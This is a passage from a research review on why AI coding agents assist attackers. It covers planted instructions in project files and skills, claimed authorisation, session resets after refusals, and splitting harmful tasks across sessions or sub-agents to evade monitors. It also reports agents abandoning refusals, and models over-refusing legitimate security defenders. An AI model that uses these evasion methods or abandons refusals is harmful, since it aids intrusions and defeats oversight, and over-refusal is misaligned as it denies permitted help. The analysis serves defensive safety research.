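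In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured how much priority models give project files relative to other parts of an agent's context. They put two incompatible rules in different parts of the context, recorded which one the agent followed, and then swapped the rules' positions. Across 916 runs with nine models, system prompts, project files and user instructions tied for first with an average rank of 2.22, followed by tool descriptions at 3.78 and skill descriptions at 4.56. Only six of the nine models individually showed this exact order.

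A project file therefore seems to have about as much influence as the user's typed instructions, which fits with Codex giving both the same label. If models treat harmful instructions the same way, authority explains why they would follow a file as readily as a chat message, but not why they would follow it more readily. Huang and colleagues tested only four pairs of rules, all of them harmless. The low rank of skills does not make them a poor tool for attackers, because a criminal's skill has no competing instruction to override.

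The order did not include tool results, but experiments on planted instructions suggest that current models are often less likely to follow instructions found there. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected real attempts by outsiders to steer agents with text hidden on GitHub and replayed 43 of them to five current models. Four models followed none of them, and the fifth, the smallest and fastest, followed 8.

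Models have been less likely to resist malicious skills. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), two agents explicitly refused in only 1.99 per cent of 5,629 runs. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) compared the same user tasks with and without a malicious skill and found that the skill consistently increased unsafe behaviour, perhaps because agents treated its procedures as legitimate guidance. Agents may trust text presented as guidance more than text they come across while working. However, these studies used different attacks and models, so their results are not directly comparable.

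The user's own request can also change how an agent interprets a file. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in 20 real software projects and varied the task, the wording of the request and any extra rules the agent received. The main experiment in their benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), consists of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. They counted how often the agent called the planted content suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it.

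The wording of the request made little difference, if any. Agents raised an alert in 11.8 per cent of runs when the request was plainly worded and 8.1 per cent when it was vague and full of typos, a difference that was not statistically significant. The task mattered much more. Agents raised an alert in 30.9 per cent of runs when the user asked them to set up the project, but only 8.2 per cent when the user asked them to run its tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent setting up a project inspects its configuration, while an agent running tests treats the test files as tools.

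Very short requests reduced the attack's success somewhat, but the paper gives conflicting reasons in two passages. The first is that the agent explores more and discovers the malicious files, and the second is that it does less work and never reaches them. The paper's example supports the second reason, since the agent made 37 tool calls after the short request and 52 after the ordinary one.

CIPR tests files that an attacker plants to target an innocent user, so it is only indirect evidence about criminals who write their own instruction files. It does suggest that what an agent notices in a file depends on the task it is doing.

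### What if the claim matters more than the file?

Cisco Talos found that attackers got help in ordinary chat simply by claiming to have permission. If a typed claim is enough, putting the same claim in a file may do little more than save retyping, which is a serious objection to focusing on files. The claim of permission would then explain both the successes in chat and the cover story in the extortionist's file.

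Experiments on such claims give mixed results, and some have found more refusals when the claims are present. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024, on 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an American college competition. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the students' authority or the competition, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them.

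The students chose when to mention their authority, and they may have done so when their requests were more sensitive. To check, the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because retrying only the refused requests can lower the rate but not raise it, and a model may answer on the second try by chance. The overall figures also imply that only about 135 requests contained a claim, so the fall amounts to about a dozen answers.

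*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the researchers added the claims of authority themselves. Putting an unverifiable claim before harmless requests made four small open-weight models refuse more often. But a model has little reason to refuse a harmless request, so the claim may serve only as a hint that something sensitive is coming.

With harmful content, claims seem to have the opposite effect. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), nine open-weight models acting as monitors approved 15.6 per cent of harmful items without a claim and 29.8 per cent with an unsupported one in one benchmark, and 53.0 and 73.5 per cent in another. This is the best-controlled evidence for the claim explanation, although the models only judged requests and did not carry them out.

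Models also reject some claims of permission. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) quotes a conversation in which a user posed as a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code to test the site's login. Claude Code refused because it could not verify the claim. In the paper's examples, it also refused a request to attack a well-known public website but accepted one to attack an address on the user's own computer. The paper argues that models judge such requests mainly by their wording and seldom investigate the target. If so, a claim of permission is one of several details that can make a request look legitimate, and its effect will depend on the rest of the request.

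An explanation based on claims of authorized testing fits more of the criminal cases than one based on where the instructions appear. It doesn't easily explain why a model would carry out requests that no testing contract could excuse, such as writing a ransom note. The two factors could also work together, since a model might trust a claim more when it appears in a project's standing guidance than when a stranger types it just before asking for an attack.

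### Leaving a refusal behind

A refusal in the context may make a model more likely to refuse again. If so, an attacker can reduce the chance of refusal by starting a new session, even without an instruction file. CyberXero, the criminal who ran 51 agents, got around refusals partly by resetting sessions.

Restarting could also work by chance. If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who starts seven new sessions has a 52 per cent chance of getting help at least once. This would be true even if the old refusal had no influence on the model. To show that it did, an experiment would have to compare new sessions with repeated requests in the old one.

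No published study appears to have made that comparison for refused intrusion requests. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) comes closest. It gives nine coding agents a series of routine-looking tickets that together create a security flaw. Each ticket normally starts a new session, but in one variation the agent keeps the earlier conversation. This tests whether agents miss the harm in a divided task because they have lost the context. The tickets express no harmful intent, so the design does not show what an agent does when an earlier explicit refusal is no longer in its context.

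Evidence from JAWS-Bench suggests that a model can abandon a refusal that is still in its context. Saha and colleagues gave openly malicious requests to seven models, both on their own and inside a coding agent called OpenHands. On average, the models produced harmful code 1.6 times as often inside the agent. In the logs, models refused at first, received an automatic message to continue, and then recast the request as a demonstration or teaching material. Over further steps, they turned fragments of code into complete programs. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 34 to 15 per cent inside the agent, partly because it stopped to ask questions that nobody answered.

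So an attacker does not always need a new session to get past a refusal, though starting one might help, especially with a model that would otherwise keep refusing. Delay may also make refusals less likely. In *SkillHarm* (2026), agents explicitly refused much less often when an attack altered a skill in one session and used it to cause harm in a later one. The researchers attribute this to the delay, which they say made the malicious purpose harder to see.

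### Does training for long tasks weaken refusal?

Developers train coding agents to persist until a job is done, and that training could weaken refusal even if it includes nothing harmful. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* by further training five models on examples of ordinary agent work. They trained three open models separately for web browsing and coding, and two commercial models for coding only. They gave each model harmful tasks before and after the training.

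| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | not tested | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
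| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | not tested | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training. Part of this increase must come from greater skill, because the training also made the models better at harmless tasks. Qwen2.5, for example, completed four times as many web tasks as before, even though it refused more of them. Refusal rates are therefore a better test of the explanation. They fell for all five models on coding tasks, by 3 to 17 percentage points, but rose for two of the three models on web tasks.

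Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), models trained this way to use a search tool gradually lost the safety they had learned earlier. Adding a penalty during training restored it without making their answers less accurate.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined the internal workings of models after harmless further training had weakened their refusals. A detector built for the original model could still identify the request as harmful. The change appeared just before the model began its answer. In both this study and Rodríguez and colleagues' study of models given tools, recognition of harm mostly survived while its link to refusal weakened.

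It is uncertain how far this applies to Claude Code or Codex. Hahm and colleagues used small or older models and did not include refusal examples in the extra training, whereas a commercial developer can train a model for agent tasks and refusal together. Recent commercial models also refused at a high rate in Kumar and Maple's chat condition, so they have not lost the ability to refuse in general. If agent training has weakened their refusals, the effect probably appears mainly when they act or when the harm is less obvious.

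Longer tasks can also give a model more chances to refuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and found that they refused markedly more often over a whole run than at the first step. Some agents began a harmful task and stopped partway through, though others never refused. A model's training to finish jobs can therefore push it to continue while the evidence it gathers during a job pushes it to stop.

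### An experiment that would separate place from claim

An experiment could test the effects of location and claimed permission together by placing the same text in three places: a chat turn, an instruction file that the harness loads at launch, and a tool result returned when the agent opens a file. Each version would appear once with an authorisation claim and once with a neutral sentence of the same length, for six conditions in total. The tests would run on isolated machines, so an agent that complied would harm nobody.

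Every run should use the same model, tools and permissions, and start in a new session. The tools must be visible in every condition, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that the mere presence of tools reduces refusals. Each run should also contain the same short chat message asking the agent to do the job described in the project notes. Otherwise, an agent might ignore the tool result simply because the user never asked it to act on the text. In the chat condition, the notes would appear below the message.

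The choice of tasks matters as much as the layout. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) began with 7,664 requests from public tests, and screening left only 9 to 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes followed. A request that a model always refuses or always accepts cannot reveal a modest effect of where the request appears. The experiment would need many borderline security tasks, plus some plainly criminal ones to test whether the effects extend to them.

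The same study separates three things that testers often count as one refusal: a filter that blocks the request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter that blocks the output. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, a filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4 per cent, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent. An experimenter who combined these could mistake the effect of a filter that reads only chat turns for the model's own behaviour. Experimenters should also record every tool call in the run, because a model can refuse in words while it acts, or act at first and refuse later.

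If refusals were less common for the instruction file and the tool result than for chat, by the same amount and with or without the claim, that would support the explanation based on chat-centred training. If they fell only for the instruction file, its authority would be the better explanation. If the claim reduced refusals equally in all three places, the attackers' choice of a file would be mainly a matter of convenience. If the claim worked much better in the file than in chat, that would mean the place and the claim reinforce each other.

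Detecting a fall in refusals from 60 to 50 per cent between two conditions would take about 390 independent runs in each, or roughly 2,300 for all six. Showing that the claim works 10 points better in one place than in another would take about twice as many. Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent, so using many different tasks would help more than repeating a few tasks many times.

A further condition should put the claim in the instruction file and the harmful request in chat, because the extortionist appears to have worked that way. Separating them may have an effect, since *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) reports that models reviewing applications, such as insurance claims, can favour an unverified statement when it arrives in a separate message.

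The same setup could test the effect of a new session. After a refusal, the experimenter would repeat the request in the same session in half the runs and in a new session in the other half, with no instruction file in either. The effect of agent training is harder for outsiders to study in commercial models, because only the developer has versions of the same model from before and after that training.

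## Can a model recognise a harmful plan from one piece of it?

The explanations so far assume that the model's context showed that a job was harmful. When an attacker splits an intrusion into small tasks, a run of the model may receive only one of them, and even a model with excellent judgement may have no reason to refuse it.

Most steps in an intrusion, such as scanning a network or testing its passwords, are dual-use tasks that defenders also need. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks drawn from vulnerable software, splits each task into explaining a flaw, demonstrating it and writing a program that exploits it. These grow more dangerous in that order, but defenders may need all three. The boundary between the last two is also vague, because programmers use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently in public code. A model that judges each task on its own has to help some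 attackers or turn away many defenders.

### The odds after one task and after five

An example with invented numbers shows how little one task reveals about a requester. Suppose that one requester in 100 is malicious, and that malicious requesters are three times as likely as honest ones to ask for each of five tasks. The odds that a requester is malicious start at 1 to 99, and each task they ask for triples those odds. After one task, the odds are 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 99), or about 3 per cent. After all five, they are 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 per cent.

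| Tasks seen | Odds if independent | Probability if independent | Probability if later tasks count for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21.4% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45.0% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71.1% | 13.3% |

A model that refused at a 3 per cent probability of malice would turn away 33 honest people for every attacker, compared with about two for every five attackers at 71 per cent. The result depends heavily on how rare attackers are. If only one requester in 10,000 were malicious, all five tasks together would raise the probability to 2.4 per cent.

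The 71 per cent figure requires the tasks to be independent, so that an honest requester who asks for one is no more likely to ask for the others, and the same is true of a malicious one. Security tasks are not independent, since a hired tester who scans a network usually goes on to test its passwords. If everyone who asked for one task asked for all five, the last four would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 3 per cent. The table's last column shows a case in between, where each task after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Correlation can also make a combination more suspicious than its parts. The mix of targets in the 2025 espionage campaign would have been an example if it had appeared in a single context.

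If the attacker splits the five tasks across separate sessions, the evidence in each session supports a probability of only 3 per cent. Reaching 71 per cent requires seeing all five tasks and having a reason to connect them.

### The same job, whole and in pieces

An attacker may not need to deceive the stronger model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using models that are now long out of date. They wrote 300 tasks that each called for a program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused them, while Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, attempted them but seldom succeeded. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, 43 per cent of attempts succeeded, as judged by GPT-4, compared with about 3 per cent at most for either model alone. Claude received only an ordinary request for secure code,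 which no sensible refusal training would teach it to decline. The gain from this pairing was among the largest, and pairing Claude with a smaller Llama model succeeded only 4 per cent of the time.

Many misuse tests are too easy to show how much a strong model adds to what a weak one can do alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore kept only questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. On fifty multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent correctly when asked directly. The score rose to 51 per cent when a weak model split each question into harmless-looking ones, put those to GPT-5 and used the replies to choose the final answer. The weak model must have guessed some answers correctly, whereas a refusal can never be a lucky guess, so GPT-5 contributed less than the 50-point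 rise suggests. Splitting the questions barely helped with o3-mini, which already answered 78 per cent correctly when asked directly.

Agents also refuse harmful tasks less often when they receive them in pieces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful computer tasks, such as stealing data and falsifying audit records. Six of the agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 per cent of the tasks when they received them whole. The researchers then divided each task into about six pieces and cleared the conversation after each piece. The same six agents refused at least one piece in only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent of tasks. They fully completed 43 to 68 per cent of the divided tasks, compared with at most 2.8 per cent of the whole ones.

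In some tasks, the agent had access to the missing information, because one piece put harmful details into a file and a later piece referred to that file. An agent that read the file critically might have noticed the harm. The fall in refusals therefore includes both cases where the agent could not have known about the harm and cases where it overlooked available information.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, kept the pieces of a harmful plan the same and changed only how nine models received them. They ran 1,080 trials with two goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, and counted a trial as successful if it produced at least half of the components they were looking for. The success rate was 18.7 per cent when all the pieces came in one message, 26 per cent when they came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each went to a new session. Refusals made up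 a smaller share of the failures the more the pieces were separated.

This is good evidence that seeing the pieces together helps a model refuse, though two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful difference. But each piece came with its own innocent explanation. Several unrelated explanations in one message may look suspicious even when each alone does not, so an attacker with one consistent story might gain less from splitting the pieces across sessions.

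### When the purpose is in the context but disguised

The potential benefit of better refusal training depends on where the harmful purpose is. It may be in the model's context but disguised by a cover story, spread over a long session, or present only in a program or another model outside that context.

In the 2025 extortion case, Claude's context contained both the cover story and the requests that contradicted it. In principle, training could help a great deal in such cases. A developer could train a model on examples where it refuses requests that contradict the stated purpose and fully helps with similar requests that fit it.

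Such training would also have to teach models not to treat earlier cooperation as permission. *Same Request, Different Boundary*, a 2026 paper, tested eight models on 150 cybersecurity requests. In one, a user who claimed to be testing his own website asked for help getting around its limit on login attempts. The model refused when asked directly but complied when the conversation already contained an earlier request that had been accepted, even though that request was no evidence that he owned the site.

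A careful attacker can ask only for things that a real tester would need. Every request then fits the cover story, so the model has no inconsistency to detect, and more training on detecting inconsistencies will not help.

### When the purpose is spread over a session

In a long session, the model may have every piece of the plan in its context even though no single piece reveals it. The model then has to combine the pieces, as the calculation combines five weak pieces of evidence. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, a 2026 study of agents that operate computers, suggests that these agents look for harm mainly when they first receive a task and rarely reconsider afterwards. Agents could be trained to keep checking as they work.

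*MOSAIC-Bench* shows that coding agents can fail to recognise a harmful plan even when they can see its pieces. It gave nine agents 199 series of routine tickets, each designed to produce a security flaw. The agents produced the flaw in 53 to 86 per cent of the series and refused only twice. When the researchers asked four of the agents openly for the same flaws, the rate was between 0 and 20 per cent.

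When the agents kept the whole conversation, the rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3 but only 2 points for GPT-5.4. The paper puts the effect at about half of the gap between the divided and the open requests, but its figures for the four agents tested both ways imply 4 to 35 per cent. Most of the problem remained even when the agents could see everything, perhaps because an honest but careless team could have written the same tickets.

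The same models could often find the flaws when told to look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote exploitable code in 59 per cent of the series. As a reviewer instructed to think like an attacker, it approved only 3 per cent of the exploitable changes. That instruction made the reviewer's job easier, as did receiving all the changes at once. Still, the difference suggests that the models have some ability to find these flaws, which training could build on.

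Researchers have tried to train models to pay this kind of attention. *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model assess the user's underlying intent at every turn and decide whether to comply before replying. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to collect cues from the whole dialogue before choosing a response. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a separate moderator to warn the main model, and reported that this cut the success of attacks spread over several turns by 51.2 per cent. These methods address conversations, whereas a coding agent's session can contain hundreds of commands and results. The harness may also condense the early part of a long session before the later pieces of a plan arrive.

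Experiments with monitors give some idea of how much evidence a full history adds. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested sequential monitors, small models that assess a user's requests together as they accumulate. These detected about 93 per cent of decomposition attacks, according to *MOSAIC-Bench*. But Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

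Pramod and colleagues turned Chen's divided tasks into full agent conversations and compared 17 monitor set-ups. They scored each set-up by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A monitor given only the agent's current message scored 0.90, and one given the whole history scored 0.96. When allowed to wrongly flag up to a tenth of harmless conversations, the first caught 78 per cent of the harmful ones and the second caught 96 per cent.

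The score of 0.90 from single messages was probably so high because many of the pieces did not look harmless. In the paper's main example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords well before it reaches its final goal. Brown and Sabbaghi's biology questions were much better disguised. An off-the-shelf detector scored 0.60 on single questions, and 0.76 after training on the same kind of attack. A larger model scored 0.71 on single questions and 0.86 when it could read the most suspicious requests from a user's history, though an attacker could still weaken this method by adding many harmless questions. Results on "decomposition" therefore depend on how harmless the pieces look, and a high score on one dataset may be a poor guide to performance on another.

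Timing the alarm is also difficult. In only half of the harmful conversations did the best of Pramod and colleagues' monitors raise its first alarm after the agent's first harmful act but before the agent completed its goal. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparation. An early alarm does stop an attack, but it may also stop an honest user who is taking the same preparatory steps. A model that learned to refuse at that point would have the same problem. A single language model wrote all the conversations in this benchmark, so real sessions may be harder or easier to judge.

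Splitting a task into steps within one conversation does not always make a model more likely to comply. *Same Request, Different Boundary* reports that the eight models it tested complied with 445 of 600 direct requests, but with only 343 of 600 in the neutral version of its gradual decomposition test. A third of the requests were harmless, so part of the drop may reflect less help for honest users.

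### When only an outer program holds the purpose

Refusal training helps least when the purpose never enters the model's context. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system that hid the purpose in this way and used it on hard hacking-contest problems. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, was given the goal and passed small jobs to sub-agents running the stronger GPT-5.2. It described each job as ordinary engineering, and each sub-agent started with an empty conversation. The open model solved none of the problems alone, but solved 37 to 40 per cent with the sub-agents' help.

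A monitor that read one sub-agent's context at a time caught the system about 20 per cent of the time. With a similar rate of false alarms, the same monitor caught nearly every attack that divided the work within a single context. The sub-agent set-up is closer to Hephaestus, and perhaps to GTG-1002, than most experiments are.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that there is a limit to how well even a better monitor or a better-trained model could recognise such pieces from their content. Suppose that three accounts each ask for a different part of a program. The accounts could belong to a single attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers who never meet. If the requests and everything else the service can observe are the same in both cases, any method must treat both cases the same way. Even a perfect understanding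 of each request does not help, because the harm depends on where the answers go.

Researchers tested this with 91 divided programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same functions. A method was allowed to block at most 1 per cent of those honest requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best method within these limits still let 98 per cent of attacks succeed. A method with perfect information about which function each request would supply stopped every attack, but only by blocking 22 per cent of those honest requests.

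These results apply when the service cannot link the attacker's accounts and honest people ask for the same things. The researchers built the benchmark to meet those conditions, and real attackers may leave more clues. This choice explains some of the disagreement between studies. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) detected more than 76 per cent of malicious goals in anonymous traffic from content alone, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2 per cent of requests. In the later benchmark, which included many honest requests for identical functions, TwinGate blocked no attacks at the settings chosen to stay within the limits.

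Training could still help when the outer planner is a model, because that model has the whole goal in its context. But an attacker can use an open model with weak or no refusals as the planner, write the plan into ordinary code, or do the planning themselves. When a sub-agent receives a truly ordinary task, training could stop the attack only by teaching the model to refuse that task for everyone. The developer may have more information than the model, because the developer can compare sessions from the same account.

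### Could the model ask for a reason or for proof?

A model that cannot tell what a task is for could ask. As in the earlier calculation, the answer is useful only if honest and malicious requesters give it at different rates. If both claim to be authorised testers equally often, the claim does not change the odds of malice. If nine in ten attackers make the claim but only six in ten honest users do, it multiplies those odds by 1.5 and should make the model slightly more suspicious. Isak and Dressman similarly consider stated intent weak evidence, because anyone can reword a prompt but disguising what the agent has produced is harder.

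Treating a claim of authority as a warning sign can also lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. In Campbell and colleagues' study of students defending networks, the models refused 50.0 per cent of requests that combined such a claim with terms like "exploit", and 28.7 per cent of requests that used such terms without a claim. Judging from the study's overall figures, only about ten requests had both, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But all of these students were authorised, so a model that distrusted the claim would have wrongly denied them help.

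Asking for proof of authorisation does not solve the problem, because a contract or a letter from the target's owner reaches the model as text, and an attacker can write that text as easily as a cover story. Asking is even less useful when the job is divided among sub-agents, because a sub-agent gets its answer from the program that assigned the task.

Better proof has to come from outside the conversation. The service could check the customer's identity, or contact the target's owner through an address that the customer did not supply. It could also ask the customer to prove control of the target system by placing a code on it, though an intruder who had already broken in could do the same. Sun and Zhao's team lists reliable links between accounts, limited authorisation and restricted tools among the measures that could get around the limit they proved, but notes that such measures can reduce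 honest users' access and privacy. Refusal training alone cannot provide any of these measures, although training could teach a model to rely on a verified permission and to distrust a typed one.

Asking users their purpose can still catch careless attackers, because the model can compare a specific answer with later requests. Someone who claims to be testing his own home network would have trouble explaining a request to attack a company's server. The model can notice the contradiction only if the same run receives both the answer and the later request.

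## What have developers changed in training and testing?

Better refusal training can help most when the model's context contains the harmful purpose. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it refuses harmful requests and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards matter most here because the attackers in most of the documented intrusions used Claude Code. In the company's tests, its recent models refuse roughly nine in ten openly malicious requests made inside Claude Code, but Anthropic does not say whether any of those requests reached the model through a file.

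### How Anthropic tests Claude Code for misuse

In the 2026 version of the test, Anthropic gives a model Claude Code's standard tools and 122 prompts, and runs each prompt ten times. Half of the prompts break the company's usage policy, such as requests for malware, code that floods websites with traffic, or software that monitors people without their consent. The other half are dual-use or harmless tasks that Claude should help with, such as scanning a network or analysing the output of a penetration test. Anthropic reports how often the model refuses the malicious prompts and how often it helps with the legitimate ones. Both figures are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the malicious half.

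Scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives results for an older test called "agentic coding" and an earlier version of the Claude Code test with 49 malicious prompts. Without added safeguards, Opus 4.1 refused 96.0 per cent of the malicious requests in the older test but only 48.2 per cent in the Claude Code test. Opus 4.5 refused 100 per cent and 77.8 per cent on the same tests. Anthropic called the older test saturated, meaning that models had little room left to improve on it. The card for Opus 4.6 still included it, but the card for Opus 4.8 has only the Claude Code test.

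The table below gives the Claude Code results from the cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Opus 5 (July) and Mythos 5.1 (September). The first figure in each cell is the percentage of malicious requests the model refused, and the second is the percentage of legitimate requests it helped with.

| Model | Opus 4.8 card | Sonnet 5 card | Opus 5 card | Mythos 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 / 92.9 | 76.6 / 97.3 | – | – |
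| Mythos Preview | 95.4 / 91.1 | 96.2 / 89.2 | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.1 / 92.1 | 95.2 / 94.8 | 89.4 / 99.8 | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | 90.3 / 99.6 | 90.3 / 99.6 | 90.7 / 99.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 92.4 / 91.6 | 92.4 / 91.6 | 90.7 / 96.9 |
| Opus 5 | – | – | 89.0 / 99.8 | 83.6 / 99.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | – | 90.3 / 98.4 |

These scores are for the models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. This matters most for Mythos, because the company also offers the same underlying model under the name Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

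The same model can get different scores in different cards. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate fell by almost 13 percentage points between two cards, and Opus 4.8's fell by almost 6. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the test. A reader therefore can't tell whether refusals have improved or worsened by comparing one model's score in one card with another model's score in a later card.

Even comparisons within a card may be unreliable. Between June and July, Opus 4.8's scores changed, while those of Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 stayed the same to two decimal places. Anthropic probably reran the test on Opus 4.8 and copied the other two models' scores from the earlier card. If so, the July table mixes two versions of the test. Anthropic also said in June that Mythos 5's scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but in the Sonnet 5 card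 from the same month, Mythos 5 refused fewer malicious coding requests than either.

The scores are also uncertain because there are few prompts. If a model treats a prompt the same way every time, running it ten times adds little information, and a 90 per cent score on 61 prompts has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way. The clearest improvement is therefore from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, because Anthropic tested both for the same card and the gap was almost 30 points. The 2026 scores show no clear trend.

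Averages also don't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying a prompt. Opus 5's September score of 83.6 per cent could mean that it always refused 51 of the 61 malicious prompts and always accepted the other ten. Or the model could have accepted every prompt about one time in six, in which case an attacker who made ten independent attempts at any prompt would have an 83 per cent chance of getting help. Anthropic does not publish the results for each prompt, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

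Raising the refusal rate can also mean helping with fewer legitimate requests. In the June card, Sonnet 5's refusal rate on malicious requests was 15.8 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6's, but the share of legitimate requests it helped with was 5.8 points lower. If one in 100 people making sensitive security requests is malicious, as in the earlier calculation, then out of 10,000 requests Sonnet 5 would refuse about 16 more malicious ones than Sonnet 4.6 and fail to help with about 570 more legitimate ones. The second number may be lower in practice, because Sonnet 5 did better on legitimate requests in September's version of the test.

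### Where the tests put the harmful goal

In these cards, Anthropic describes the malicious half of the Claude Code test only as "prompts" or "requests". It does not say whether the harmful goal appears in a chat turn, an instruction file, a tool result or a series of small tasks. The wording suggests that each test is one typed request whose text makes the harm fairly plain. None of the descriptions mentions a CLAUDE.md file, a skill or a claim of authorisation.

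Anthropic published sample tasks from its test of agents that operate a computer. One asks the agent to write an email claiming to have hacked someone and demanding Bitcoin. Another asks it to collect the usernames of people who post about gambling addiction, for targeted marketing. In both, the request itself contains the harmful goal. The 2025 extortionist, by contrast, seems to have reached the ransom notes only after a long session of work that fitted his cover story.

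Anthropic also tests whether models will run two kinds of influence campaign, one to discourage people from voting for a candidate and another to inflame social divisions. In April 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview's completion rate was close to zero because the model generally refused from the start. Anthropic's investigators later found operators who had used Claude for influence campaigns across hundreds of sessions. Those operators may have used weaker models, and their political aims may have looked less objectionable than voter suppression. But near-total refusal of an openly stated campaign evidently doesn't reliably predict how Claude will respond when someone gives it a persona and a doctrine file.

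Anthropic does vary where malicious text appears when it tests for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads for an innocent user. These tests cover code, web pages and other tool results, and they are more demanding than the misuse test. In the coding version, an automated attacker that has practised on earlier models makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 could reason first, only 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

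In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic defends such adaptive tests by warning that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". The same objection applies to the company's test of 61 malicious prompts. Anthropic runs each prompt ten times and does not mention rephrasing any, whereas the attackers in Mexico and in the OALABS logs rephrased requests after a refusal.

Anthropic used to report one test that was closer to the criminal cases. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, included "direct" attacks by malicious users, such as trying to override the system prompt or manipulating the data stored for a session. In the Opus 4.5 card, attacks succeeded more often against every model when the test included direct attacks and jailbreaks as well as attacks by outsiders. By Opus 4.8, Anthropic had dropped the direct attacks from this part of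 the card, on the grounds that this part concerned third parties who hijack a user's agent. It has since stopped using the benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score.

The closest tests to one of standing instructions use harmful system prompts. Like an instruction file, a system prompt enters the context before the first chat turn and stays there. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 strongly resisted knowingly cooperating with such prompts, which "no longer appears to represent a significant avenue for misuse". Sonnet 5 was somewhat more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic writes that the rate remained low. These results suggest that putting a harmful goal in standing text is not enough by itself to stop a model from refusing. But a system prompt has a different level of authority from a project file, and the Opus 4.5 result does not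 cover cases where a cover story deceives the model.

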